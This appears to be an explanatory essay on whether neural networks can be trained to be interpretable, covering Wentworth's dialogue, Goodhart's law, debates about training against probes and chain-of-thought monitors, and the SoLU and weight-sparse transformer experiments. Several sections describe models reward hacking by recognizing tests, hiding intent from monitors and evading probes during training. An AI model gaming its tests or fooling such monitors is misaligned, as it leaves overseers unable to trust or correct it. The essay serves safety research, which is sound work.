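# Wentworth's "Why Not Just Train For Interpretability?" and Goodhart's law

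## What Wentworth's post argues

"Why Not Just Train For Interpretability?" is a short dialogue by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. It was posted on the forum LessWrong on 21 November 2025, according to the site's index. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a model computes internally, and also the research into this. Most of that research analyses neural networks that have already been trained. The dialogue is about designing a network to be readable from the start instead. Wentworth thinks this will fail, because the designer has to guess how the world divides into concepts and will guess wrong. The post belongs to his series "Why Not Just...", about AI safety proposals that seem too easy to him. An earlier post in the series was about handing alignment research over to an AI.

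### Why trained networks are hard to read

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers, adds the results, applies a simple function (replacing negatives with zero, say) and passes on a new list. The stored numbers, called weights, stay the same from one input to the next, while the lists the network computes, called activations, change with every input. Training sets the weights. The designer writes a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the outputs are, and an algorithm repeatedly nudges every weight in whichever direction lowers the loss.

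Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability*, an essay from an interpretability company, points out that developers have complete access to a model's weights and activations. They lack a translation of these numbers into terms people understand, and the loss function doesn't supply one because it normally scores only the model's outputs. The set of concepts into which a mind or model divides its world is its ontology. *What is ontology*, an introductory essay, uses two tic-tac-toe players to show that good play doesn't reveal a player's ontology. Greg's concepts are those of a grid, so he can tell whether two squares touch. Susan's concepts are closer to arithmetic, so she can tell whether a move is even, but adjacency means nothing to her. Two training algorithms could produce one agent of each kind.

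Looking at single neurons, the individual positions in a layer's list of activations, doesn't settle the question either. Networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, which is called superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular account, describes researchers who used smaller networks to map these combinations. They had early successes, such as finding a combination that stood for "God" in a model of 512 neurons, but by 2024–2025 researchers in the field were confused again.

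The opposite approach is therefore appealing. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* describes it as training a model that is already explainable. A designer can do this through the architecture, meaning how the parts connect, or through an extra term in the loss that rewards some readable property.

### Simplicio's decision trees

In the dialogue, a character called Simplicio proposes giving a network the shape of a decision tree and training it, or training several tree-shaped "experts" and mixing them. A decision tree sorts a case by a sequence of questions, such as whether an applicant is over thirty and, if so, whether their income is above a certain sum. Anyone can follow the path from the first question to the result. Simplicio thinks whether his proposal works is an empirical question, since nobody can know before trying.

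Wentworth answers that people did try. Random forests, popular in the 2000s, are large collections of decision trees that vote on the answer. The trees are grown with some randomness so that they differ. The forests performed poorly by today's standards, and their internals were a mess. Someone who searched could find some interpretable structure, much as in today's networks, but could not tell what the pieces represented just by looking at the trees.

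A system built from readable parts can still be unreadable. One reason is size. Wentworth gave another in an earlier post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a textbook causal diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, either of them wets the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The diagram looks transparent because its nodes are labelled with words, which the mathematics never uses. If the labels were random strings, a reader would have to work out what each node stands for, which is the same job as working out what a neuron stands for. A commenter objected that the number of parts matters too, since a model with five unlabelled parts is easier to decipher than one with 5,000. That seems right, though the same commenter allowed that neither a model with a trillion parts nor one with a quadrillion is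 really readable.

### The map of New York

Simplicio wants to tweak his idea, but Wentworth cuts him off before hearing the tweak. He compares Simplicio to someone who draws a completely wrong map of New York City, then adjusts it without looking at the city or a real map of it. The adjusted map will still be completely wrong. The post's main claim is that the real world has a "preferred ontology", which people have to discover by studying the world or things trained on the world. A designer who picks an architecture because it looks tidy skips that study, as the mapmaker did.

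Wentworth's standard example of a natural ontology is a gas in a box, which he set out again three days later in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*. The molecules collide chaotically, so a tiny uncertainty about their positions soon ruins nearly every prediction about the gas, except those about conserved quantities such as the total energy. Even a superintelligence measures with limited precision, so it too would track the energy and treat the rest as random. The physics of the gas therefore determines which concept is useful, whatever kind of mind is observing it. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, his post from 2021, makes the more general claim that for most systems the information that matters far away is much smaller than the full description, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries.

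People disagree about how far this applies beyond physics. In the comments under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, one critic accepted that useful abstractions exist but doubted that there is a unique set, since languages, cultures and academic fields categorize things so differently. Another found the idea more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", which probably depends a good deal on human instincts and their evolutionary history.

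Wentworth had already used the slogan "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology" in *The Plan* (2023), a statement of his research strategy, to criticise how researchers analyse trained networks. Researchers who decide that the units of meaning are neurons, or directions in the space of activations, have also chosen an ontology for convenience. When a unit carries several unrelated concepts, he takes that as a symptom of the choice. He thinks current methods of analysis and built-in readability both guess at the ontology, so the 2025 dialogue doesn't defend the first against the second. He applies the same view to the history of AI, in which researchers who coded concepts by hand failed, and brute-force training later produced networks that discover natural concepts for themselves, though not in a form that people can see.

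The analogy doesn't explain why a designer can't simply impose a convenient set of concepts on a network, since designing a network changes it, while drawing a map of New York doesn't change the city. Wentworth's wording treats the world and "a net trained on it" as if both divide along the same lines, and his argument depends on this. If they do, a network forced into the wrong concepts will either predict badly or encode the right ones in a tangle, across parts meant for something else. Wentworth says random forests did some of both.

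### Sophisticus and the L1 penalty

A second character, Sophisticus, brings what he calls a less-straw version of the idea: sparsity, the property that most activations or most weights are zero. If only a handful of numbers are active on any input, there is less to explain. The usual way to get there is an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the activations to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

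Here $L_{\text{task}}$ scores the outputs as before, the $a_i$ are activations, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty pushes them towards zero. Wentworth supposes that several people have already tried this, with results that were not very compelling. Sophisticus would refine the method by grouping the activations with a clustering algorithm, putting the L1 penalty on the probabilities of belonging to each cluster, and adding a second L1 penalty on the weights.

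Wentworth grants that there is a lot of sparsity in the world, but asks what observation supports each of the other details. Wanting sparsity isn't a reason to choose the L1 penalty in particular, which is just a convenient way to train something sparse-ish. His point holds in a simple case, where the pair of activations (3, 0) is sparser than (1, 1) but has a larger L1 penalty, 3 rather than 2. Even a properly sparse network might be sparse in the wrong way. It isn't clear that the activations of this architecture are what should be sparse, and there is no reason to prefer this clustering algorithm over others. He asks for evidence that rules out every alternative to each detail, as a mapmaker needs evidence for every road and label.

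That standard is severe, and few of the components that make modern networks work could have met it when first tried. A researcher who worked on a recent paper about sparse models read the post as an indirect attack on that paper, and complained that the post made it sound as though people must guess a lot correctly before making any progress. Wentworth replied that the paper wasn't his target, and that the post had been in his drafts for a long time before he tidied it up and published it.

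### Would a near guess be good enough?

Sophisticus has a better argument, based on Wentworth's own theory. If natural ontologies are convergent, different learners arrive at the same concepts. A learner whose design is slightly wrong should therefore still learn roughly the right concepts, and the designer can improve the design from there.

Some of Wentworth's other writing supports this objection. In the 2021 comments he argued that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another, so pointing near enough to one is enough to identify it. He uses this to explain how people can learn a word without an enormous number of examples. *The Plan* also accepts approximate concepts for practical purposes, provided that the approximation doesn't break down somewhere. But discreteness may also count against the objection, because the argument about words assumes that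 both speakers already have the concept. A designer who doesn't yet know the concepts, and who faces a space with nothing between one and the next, may get no sign of getting closer.

Wentworth replies by asking Sophisticus to picture what happens after a wrong guess. The network's insides look like a mess, and the designer learns only one bit of information, that the guess was wrong. That bit is of little use because there are so many ways to change the design. Suppose, for illustration, that a design consists of twenty yes-or-no choices and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations works. If a trial revealed which choices were wrong, the designer could correct them all after one trial. If it reveals only that something is wrong, the designer has to try the combinations one at a time. The first failure would actually provide only about a millionth of a bit, because it was almost certain to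 happen.

The illustration's weak point is that it treats success as all-or-nothing, which a commenter challenged in the thread *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*. A wrong guess may also make the network perform worse, because it interferes with the search for good concepts during training. A right guess may improve performance by narrowing that search. Performance is graded, so the designer would learn more than a yes or no. This only partly answers the one-bit claim. Ordinary networks perform very well and remain unreadable, so good performance alone can't confirm that the concepts have become visible. Nor can the designer tell from a poor score which of the design's many details caused it.

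### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, the case runs as follows.

1. The world favours one division into concepts, and a network that predicts the world well largely adopts it.
2. People can read a network only where the parts they inspect match that division.
3. Building in readability means fixing details of the division in advance, through the architecture or the loss.
4. Nobody yet has the evidence to fix those details, so a designer's guess will almost certainly be wrong.
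5. A wrong guess produces a mess that gives almost no guidance towards a better one.

Therefore designing for readability will not work until people have learned much more about the natural ontology by other means.

The argument depends most on premise 5, the claim about feedback. An experimenter can accept that the first guess will be wrong, as first guesses in engineering usually are, and still expect the tenth to be better. Without premise 5, the argument is only advice to start with a good guess. Premise 5 is also the most testable, and some commenters offered evidence on it from sparse models and a model of DNA.

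### Training data as contact with reality

One commenter questioned the picture of a designer working blind. Training data come from the world, so a network trained on them is exposed to a great deal of information about it, including information about New York, which the designer may never have seen.

Wentworth can agree with much of this, having said himself that trained networks discover natural concepts. His difficulty is that data constrain a model's predictions and may leave its internal concepts open. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, treat the problem mathematically. They take two agents whose models make identical predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them through different hidden variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Each hidden variable accounts for everything the two observations have in common, so that once its value is known they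 are independent. The first agent can then be certain that her variable is a function of the other agent's, whichever one he uses, exactly when either observation alone is enough to work hers out:

$$\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets the condition, because you can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of the gas. Many hidden variables don't meet it, and for some pairs of observations no variable does. In those cases, even if two models agree on every prediction, the concepts of one may not translate into the other's.

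*A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* recounts a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues that supports Wentworth's argument. They found that unlabelled data alone cannot yield cleanly separated, human-meaningful representations unless something in the model or the training already favours them. But the essay draws the opposite conclusion from Wentworth's, that if data alone is not enough, someone has to build structure in.

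The commenter's objection therefore weakens premise 3 but doesn't fully vindicate the designer. A sparsity penalty constrains the form of the concepts and leaves their content, such as trees or justice, to the data, so the designer has much less to guess than someone inventing a street map. Wentworth's own programme also relies on trained networks as evidence. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, he proposes training several architectures on data from physical systems and looking for what they represent in common, though he says that how networks represent such structure is still wide open. He also mentions there that one of his candidate mathematical tools, applied to networks, has sparse activations among its approximate solutions. This gives some support to Sophisticus's general idea, though not to his clustering algorithm.

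Wentworth never names Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people optimize it. He comes closest in his reply to Sophisticus, where a designer adds patches to make things "look marginally better". A designer who keeps whichever patches improve the look is optimizing for looks, but ends up with more mess that is plainly visible. Wentworth doesn't suggest that a network might look clear but work differently underneath, and his argument would hold even if every measure of readability were perfectly accurate.

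## Goodhart's law applied to interpretability

No real measure of readability is perfectly accurate, and training on an inaccurate one creates a separate problem. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, applies to any proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. Wentworth explains the law in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), an essay on why AI alignment needs theory, with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of nails too small to be useful. They then rewarded total weight, and it made nails like lumps of steel.

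Wentworth also describes the law as a failure to generalize. Optimization pushes a system into new conditions, and the proxy was reliable only in the old ones.

In the essay, Wentworth criticizes a simple plan for making AI safe, in which people label actions or outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI on the labels. People sometimes label bad things as good, so the training selects for whatever looks good to people. This does little harm when there is little optimization, but with a lot of it he expects something like Instagram food, which is beautifully arranged and tastes mediocre. In the extreme, he expects a "Potemkin village world" with nothing behind the facade.

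The same reasoning applies if developers select for what looks interpretable. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* quotes an early version of this worry from Olah, an interpretability researcher, and his coauthors. They suggested that people could give a model feedback on how it reaches its decisions, so that it learns to be right for the right reasons, but they saw a danger in optimizing a model "to look the way we want".

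This can happen without anything resembling deception. For example, in a network that replaces negative numbers with zero, training could divide the weights leading into a layer by ten and multiply the weights leading out of it by ten. This would cut the layer's L1 penalty on activations by 90% without changing the network's outputs or making any more activations zero. Sophisticus's second penalty, on the weights, may be meant to prevent this, but Wentworth interrupts him before he can explain it.

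### Visible mess and false clarity

Wentworth's argument about ontology implies that a network designed to be readable will look like a mess. The designer would then at least learn that the attempt failed, which is the single bit of feedback Wentworth allows. Goodhart's law implies instead that the network will look clear and that the clarity will be partly false, so the designer will wrongly conclude that the attempt succeeded.

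Distinguishing the outcome Wentworth expects from the one expected under Goodhart's law requires a second measure not used in training. People could use their explanation of the network to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, or to predict how its output will change when they alter one part. If the network scores badly for readability and the predictions fail, it is the mess Wentworth expects. If it scores well but the predictions fail, the result fits Goodhart's law. If it scores well and the predictions succeed, neither argument was right about that network.

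The remedies also differ, since a designer with the wrong concepts needs more evidence about the right ones, while a designer with a misleading measure needs a better measure or less optimization. Wentworth thinks a good enough measure can exist. In his example, an engineer tries to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio by ensuring that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary can still extract information through more complicated statistical relationships. If the engineer instead makes the mutual information zero, the leaked signal is statistically independent of the internal ones, and no adversary can extract anything from it. Wentworth calls a formulation this robust the "True Name" of a concept. Nobody has one for "people understand this network", but he lists abstraction among the concepts that need one, so his search for the natural ontology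 might eventually help with both problems.

### Rewarding structure and penalizing thoughts

Simplicio and Sophisticus both want to reward a readable structure, such as a tree or sparse activations. Developers can also train a model against what an interpretability tool detects in it. The tool is often a probe, a small classifier that reads a property, such as "this claim is false", from the model's activations. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) explain that probes are attractive because they can reward a good internal process as well as a good output. They also warn that, under Goodhart's law, a monitor may stop being reliable when it becomes a training target.

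Goodhart's law is a bigger problem for this practice than for a sparsity penalty. A sparsity penalty treats every concept alike, so whether a concept escapes the measure doesn't depend on its content. Training against a probe for misbehaviour usually penalizes something that the rest of the training rewards. Suppose a model is rewarded for code that passes a set of tests. It can solve the problem, or it can reward hack by writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. If training also penalizes the model whenever a probe detects cheating, the model can keep its full reward either by solving the problem or by cheating in a way the probe misses.

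Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours more aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned ones that are harder to detect. He summarised this as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The original uses the word "partially" twice and doesn't say how large either part is, though people often cite it as a prohibition. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), a LessWrong post in favour of training on interpretability, accepts his statement and argues that the proportions could vary enormously between methods. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) also accepts both effects and tentatively supports training against monitors.

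The prohibition comes from *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He supposes that an AI produces an output X by a method M, and that people analyse M with a technique T. His rule is "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." The reason is that people use T to detect misbehaviour, and training on T teaches the model to defeat it.

Wentworth was responding to research on chains of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before answering. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing "bad thoughts" in this reasoning didn't stop most of the misbehavior and made the models hide their intent. But a model can change what it writes without changing how it represents cheating internally, so the finding makes the rule plausible for activations without establishing that it applies to them.

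Mowshowitz's rule also covers indirect pressure. If developers use a monitor to find training tasks that allow cheating, and then fix those tasks, the cheats that survive are the ones the monitor can't find. OpenAI raised this possibility itself, but said it had no evidence of it so far. Taken strictly, the rule would forbid developers from acting on anything they discover, which would make monitoring pointless. So even Mowshowitz's version has to allow some pressure and limit how much.

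### Is a probe worse than any other proxy?

The argument resumed in February 2026, when Goodfire wrote about using interpretability to guide training. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), a LessWrong question thread, one commenter thought that choosing which interpretable parts of a training update to apply would be safe only if someone understood all the parts, because otherwise the selection pressure would shift to the parts nobody understood.

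Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to critics of this kind of work in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He points out that all training optimizes some proxy for the wanted behaviour, and that developers do this to a model's outputs every day. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals, and thinks that whether training on internals is acceptable depends on facts nobody has established yet.

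A commenter offered reward models, which score outputs during training from human feedback, as a precedent. They often end in a simple linear layer, which makes them much like a probe, and training with them doesn't seem to have badly harmed interpretability. But a reward model typically reads its own activations, not those of the model being trained, so the precedent covers only a probe attached to a separate network.

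Nanda also argues that how robust a tool must be depends on what else the model can do to lower its loss, since training generally takes the easiest route. If the model can do well on a task only by breaking the tool, the tool must be very robust, but if it can also do well by behaving as the developers want, the tool only has to be harder to break than that behaviour is to learn. In the coding example, a mediocre probe might be enough when the problems are easy, because solving them would still be easier than breaking the probe.

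This seems right, but it also implies that the method should fail on harder problems, because honest solutions get harder to find while recognizing the tests stays about as easy. The probe has to withstand more pressure on the tasks where cheating is most rewarding. For some behaviours, there may be no acceptable alternative that earns the same reward. Nanda expects the technique to work best at steering how a model generalizes from its training, where several outcomes fit the training data about equally well and a small push can decide between them.

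### The last held-out test

Nanda's critics don't dispute that outputs are also a proxy, but they object that training on activations uses up the last check on the result. Developers who train on outputs can still check the chain of thought and the activations. If they train on the activations and the signs of misbehaviour disappear, the model may have improved or its internals may have become harder to read, and developers have nothing deeper to examine. These critics value internals as a held-out test, one that training has not selected the model to pass.

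Nanda's first answer is that interpretability includes many techniques, and training against a simple probe may not affect a more complex probe or one for another concept. His second is that he doubts the test is very useful yet, since he knows of no lie detector for models that he trusts. The second answer is weaker than it looks, because a tool too unreliable to use as a test is also a poor training target. A critic added that companies under commercial pressure will assume a useful method is harmless until somebody proves otherwise. Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily run the experiments, and that finding out how dangerous the method is should be a high priority.

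A commenter under *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* turned the dispute into a comparison of probabilities. Suppose a company keeps its tools out of training, discards any model they catch, and trains another until one passes. Each new model is misaligned and catchable with probability $p_c$, misaligned and uncatchable with probability $p_u$, and otherwise aligned. The chance that the model that finally passes is misaligned is then

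$$\frac{p_u}{1-p_c}$$

Training against the interpretability tools is better than discarding the models they flag only if it leaves a smaller share of misaligned models. In an invented example, 60 of 100 models are aligned, 36 are misaligned in ways the tools can detect, and 4 are misaligned in ways they can't. Discarding the 36 leaves 4 misaligned models among 64, or 6.25%. If the company trains against its tools instead, each of the 36 becomes either aligned or undetectably misaligned. The misaligned share stays below 6.25% only if no more than two of them become undetectably misaligned.

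The calculation overstates the benefit of the held-out test. It assumes that the company can discard a third of its models and that each new model is an independent draw. A company that changes nothing between attempts will probably get the same fault again, and one that keeps making changes until the tool stops flagging a fault is training against the tool by hand. The post's author also objected that a real model isn't wholly aligned or misaligned, since it misbehaves on some occasions and not on others.

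By July the two sides had moved closer. Rauno Arike, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026) that developers may train on any proxy, including a model's internals, as long as they hold out other measures that are uncorrelated with it. He takes the principle from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, who wants developers to have some test that they never train on, and to avoid training on anything similar to it. That second condition is hard to meet, because training against one monitor can weaken another that was held out, as Aether Research's *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against* (2026) reports. Developers therefore have to check, for each pair of techniques, whether one survives training on the other, as Nanda hopes it will.

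### Byrnes's open loop

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) calls straightforward training against an interpretability tool almost definitely a very bad idea for them. Byrnes makes an exception for a tool thorough enough to detect every bad thought, but he considers that a long shot. He defends a different design, based on human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to particular activity in a person's learned model of the world, and so acts as a sort of interpretability tool inside the training loop.

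Byrnes's design stores beliefs and desires separately. The beliefs are trained by predicting what will happen. The desires score each thought or plan as good or bad, and are trained by reward. The interpretability tool reads the beliefs and its output affects the reward, but the reward updates only the desires. Byrnes says the "loop doesn't close", meaning that the reward doesn't directly push the beliefs into a form the tool can't read.

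Byrnes added a correction on 13 February 2026. In his example, a probe for deception feeds into the reward, and the system's beliefs already contain two plans. Both involve deception, but only plan A sets off the probe. No prediction error would create or favour plan B. But if the system happens to carry out plan B, it escapes the penalty, and the reward makes plan B more likely next time. A plan partway towards plan B might also earn some reward, so the system could reach plan B in steps. He still finds the design much less obviously doomed than the language-model version, because the reward can't directly build a plan B that the beliefs lack.

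That protection weakens as the system gets smarter, because a system with a rich understanding of the world, including its own monitoring, will probably have a backup plan somewhere among its beliefs. Byrnes doesn't think the human version is especially robust either. When a commenter suggested that compassion holds up because understanding other people is so useful, he answered that usefulness preserves the understanding but not its link to reward. Someone can know that another person is angry and still have learned to avoid the gut reaction to that anger.

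It is also unclear how to build the design from current models, which use the same weights to predict and to choose. Another commenter suggested applying the reward's updates only to the weights responsible for desires, but conceded that such weights might not exist.

### An accurate probe over many rounds

How quickly a language model would learn to cheat without being detected by a probe depends partly on how developers use the probe in training. If they put its score directly in the loss, the training algorithm can calculate how each activation affects the score and adjust the weights accordingly. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* predicts that this will fail. Cheating is probably a complicated behaviour involving much of the network, while a simple probe reads one direction in the activations, so it's far easier to rotate the representation slightly than to unlearn the cheating.

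Reinforcement learning works differently. The model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In its basic form the update is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - \lambda P)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for an attempt, $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that the model produces it, $R$ for the task reward, $P$ for the probe's score and $\lambda$ for the size of the penalty. The probe contributes one number per attempt. Arike explains, citing a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues, that the update contains no term for changing the activations so that the same attempt would fool the probe. It can only favour attempts that the probe happened to score well.

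The post's argument for optimism starts with how reinforcement learning amplifies differences that already exist among a model's attempts. At the start of training, most of the difference in probe scores comes from whether the model cheated, and very little comes from whether the probe worked. Suppose that a model makes 32 attempts and cheats in 16 of them. If the probe is accurate, nearly all the attempts that escape the penalty are honest, so nearly all the reinforcement goes to honest behavior.

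Some made-up numbers illustrate both the argument and its limit. If the probe misses 5% of 16 cheats and never flags an honest attempt, it passes 0.8 cheats on average alongside 16 honest attempts, a ratio of 1 to 20. Now suppose that a missed cheat gets more reward than an honest attempt, because it always passes the tests, and that the ratio of cheats to honest attempts doubles every round. After three rounds the ratio is still only 6.4 to 16, so someone who stopped after two or three rounds would report a success, but after five rounds it is 25.6 to 16 in favour of cheating.

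Improving the probe delays the crossover only slightly. Halving its miss rate to 2.5% delays it by one round, and making the probe ten times as accurate delays it by three or four. The doubling matters more, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that hidden cheating earns more reward than honesty. If honest attempts earn just as much, cheating doesn't spread, which is Nanda's condition again. The second is that the misses are systematic, so that the probe always overlooks the same kind of cheating and training amplifies it. If the probe instead missed a random 5% of cheats, training would have no particular kind to amplify, and the penalty would reduce them all.

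Something similar happened when OpenAI trained a model against a chain-of-thought monitor. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, adding the monitor to the reward at first produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before, but further training taught the model to fool the monitor. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the process to natural selection. Ordinary training keeps generating new bad behaviours, the tool removes those it detects, and after many generations the remaining ones are those it can't detect. The post recommends running safety evaluations on the version of the model from before the training on interpretability tools. This keeps the tools useful, but the model tested is different from the one people will use.

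Retraining the probe every so often would catch the kind of cheat it had been missing and interrupt the doubling. Nanda thinks this would probably make the method more effective, but it worries him more than using a fixed probe. A model that evades a fixed probe may still be readable by a new one trained afterwards. If developers keep replacing the probe during training, the evasions that last are those no probe of that type can read. A commenter objected that a model which has once shifted its representations in a way a new probe could follow will probably keep doing so. Nanda answered that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable" itself.

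## Experiments with models designed to be readable

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a more readable design that Anthropic tried on language models of up to 50 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The design was meant to get more neurons to each stand for a single concept, which superposition prevents.

Superposition works because most concepts rarely occur together. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to store three concepts. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

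$$c_1=(1,0),\qquad c_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad c_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A later layer can test for a concept by multiplying the activations by that concept's direction and adding up the results. If only the first concept is present, the test gives 1 for it and −½ for each of the others, and replacing negatives with zero leaves the right answer. If the first two are both present, they interfere, and the test gives only ½ for each. Thousands of neurons have room for far more directions that barely interfere. But someone who looks at one neuron at a time sees it respond to several unrelated things.

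### Softmax Linear Units

Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues changed the simple function inside the MLP layers to a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fractions are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A single large activation keeps nearly all of its value, while a concept spread over several neurons shrinks, so training favors giving each concept its own neuron. But models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, as you'd expect if superposition helps models perform well. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, an operation that subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation.

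To measure readability, the researchers drew 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes. The evaluators had helped write the paper, but they didn't know which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes reading passages where it fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if one rule, such as any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. In the largest models, with 64 layers, the shares were 42% and 33%. That is about 25 neurons instead of 20, which could easily be chance.

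The evaluators looked at activations before the LayerNorm, and this matters a great deal. Compare a signal spread over four neurons with one concentrated in a single neuron:

| | Spread signal | Concentrated signal |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| After SoLU | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| Overall size after SoLU | 0.63 | 3.79 |
| After LayerNorm | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
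| Overall size after LayerNorm | 2 | 2 |

Overall size here is the square root of the sum of squares. Before the LayerNorm, the concentrated signal is six times as large as the spread one, so an observer could easily dismiss the spread signal as noise. After the LayerNorm, the two signals are the same size, and the spread signal is exactly what it was before SoLU. The LayerNorm also cancels SoLU's division, because dividing all the activations by the same number doesn't change the LayerNorm's output. The division therefore affects only what an observer sees before the LayerNorm, and the rest of the network would behave identically if SoLU only multiplied each activation by its exponential.

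One of the authors checked whether hidden concepts were getting through the LayerNorm. He took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and he wasn't blinded, but the effect was so striking that the authors believe it is real.

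The researchers later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the evaluators' test. A neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly, and they found that strong firings are a poorer guide to what a neuron represents once someone optimizes for those firings to be clear. This is Goodhart's law even though nobody trained a model on the evaluators' verdicts, because the design favours large activations in single neurons and the test looked only at large activations.

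Still, SoLU helped the researchers understand more. They had made almost no progress on the early MLP layers of ordinary models, but in those layers of SoLU models they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. They also learned much more from the design's failure than the single bit of information Wentworth allows for, including roughly how much superposition improved performance and where the hidden concepts went.

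### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has just a few connections, which makes it hard to spread a concept over many neurons. Shrinking numbers without making them zero can reduce an L1 penalty, but it doesn't satisfy this limit.

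The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a program, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it while the rest of the network was held at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code about equally well.

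The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections, and you can follow all of them. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model writes.

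Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", so they spent about a day of work on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and tested whether their explanations were right. When they kept the circuit and froze the rest of the network, the model could still do the task. This is weak evidence by itself, because the algorithm was searching for circuits with that property. Performance collapsed when they instead removed the circuit and left the rest of the network running. The search doesn't select for this result, so it's better evidence that the full network relies on those parts.

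Their best test was to predict which inputs the model would fail on. A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's signal over all the text so far, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. In a simplified example, a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens (words or pieces of code) has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one has an average of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, its average is only 0.05, and the model should wrongly close it with one bracket. The full model made this mistake on long lists. The researchers could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

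The circuit yielded correct predictions about new inputs, which a small circuit needn't do, so the result is evidence beyond the proxy of size. The circuit is neither the mess Wentworth describes nor an example of the false clarity associated with Goodhart's law. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that the sparse model's method wasn't just a product of its unusual design.

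The other results are less clear. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task. They only partly understood their third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread across several parts that also did other things.

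### Circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and results on the third were mixed. But the search could produce circuits that worked differently from the model they came from.

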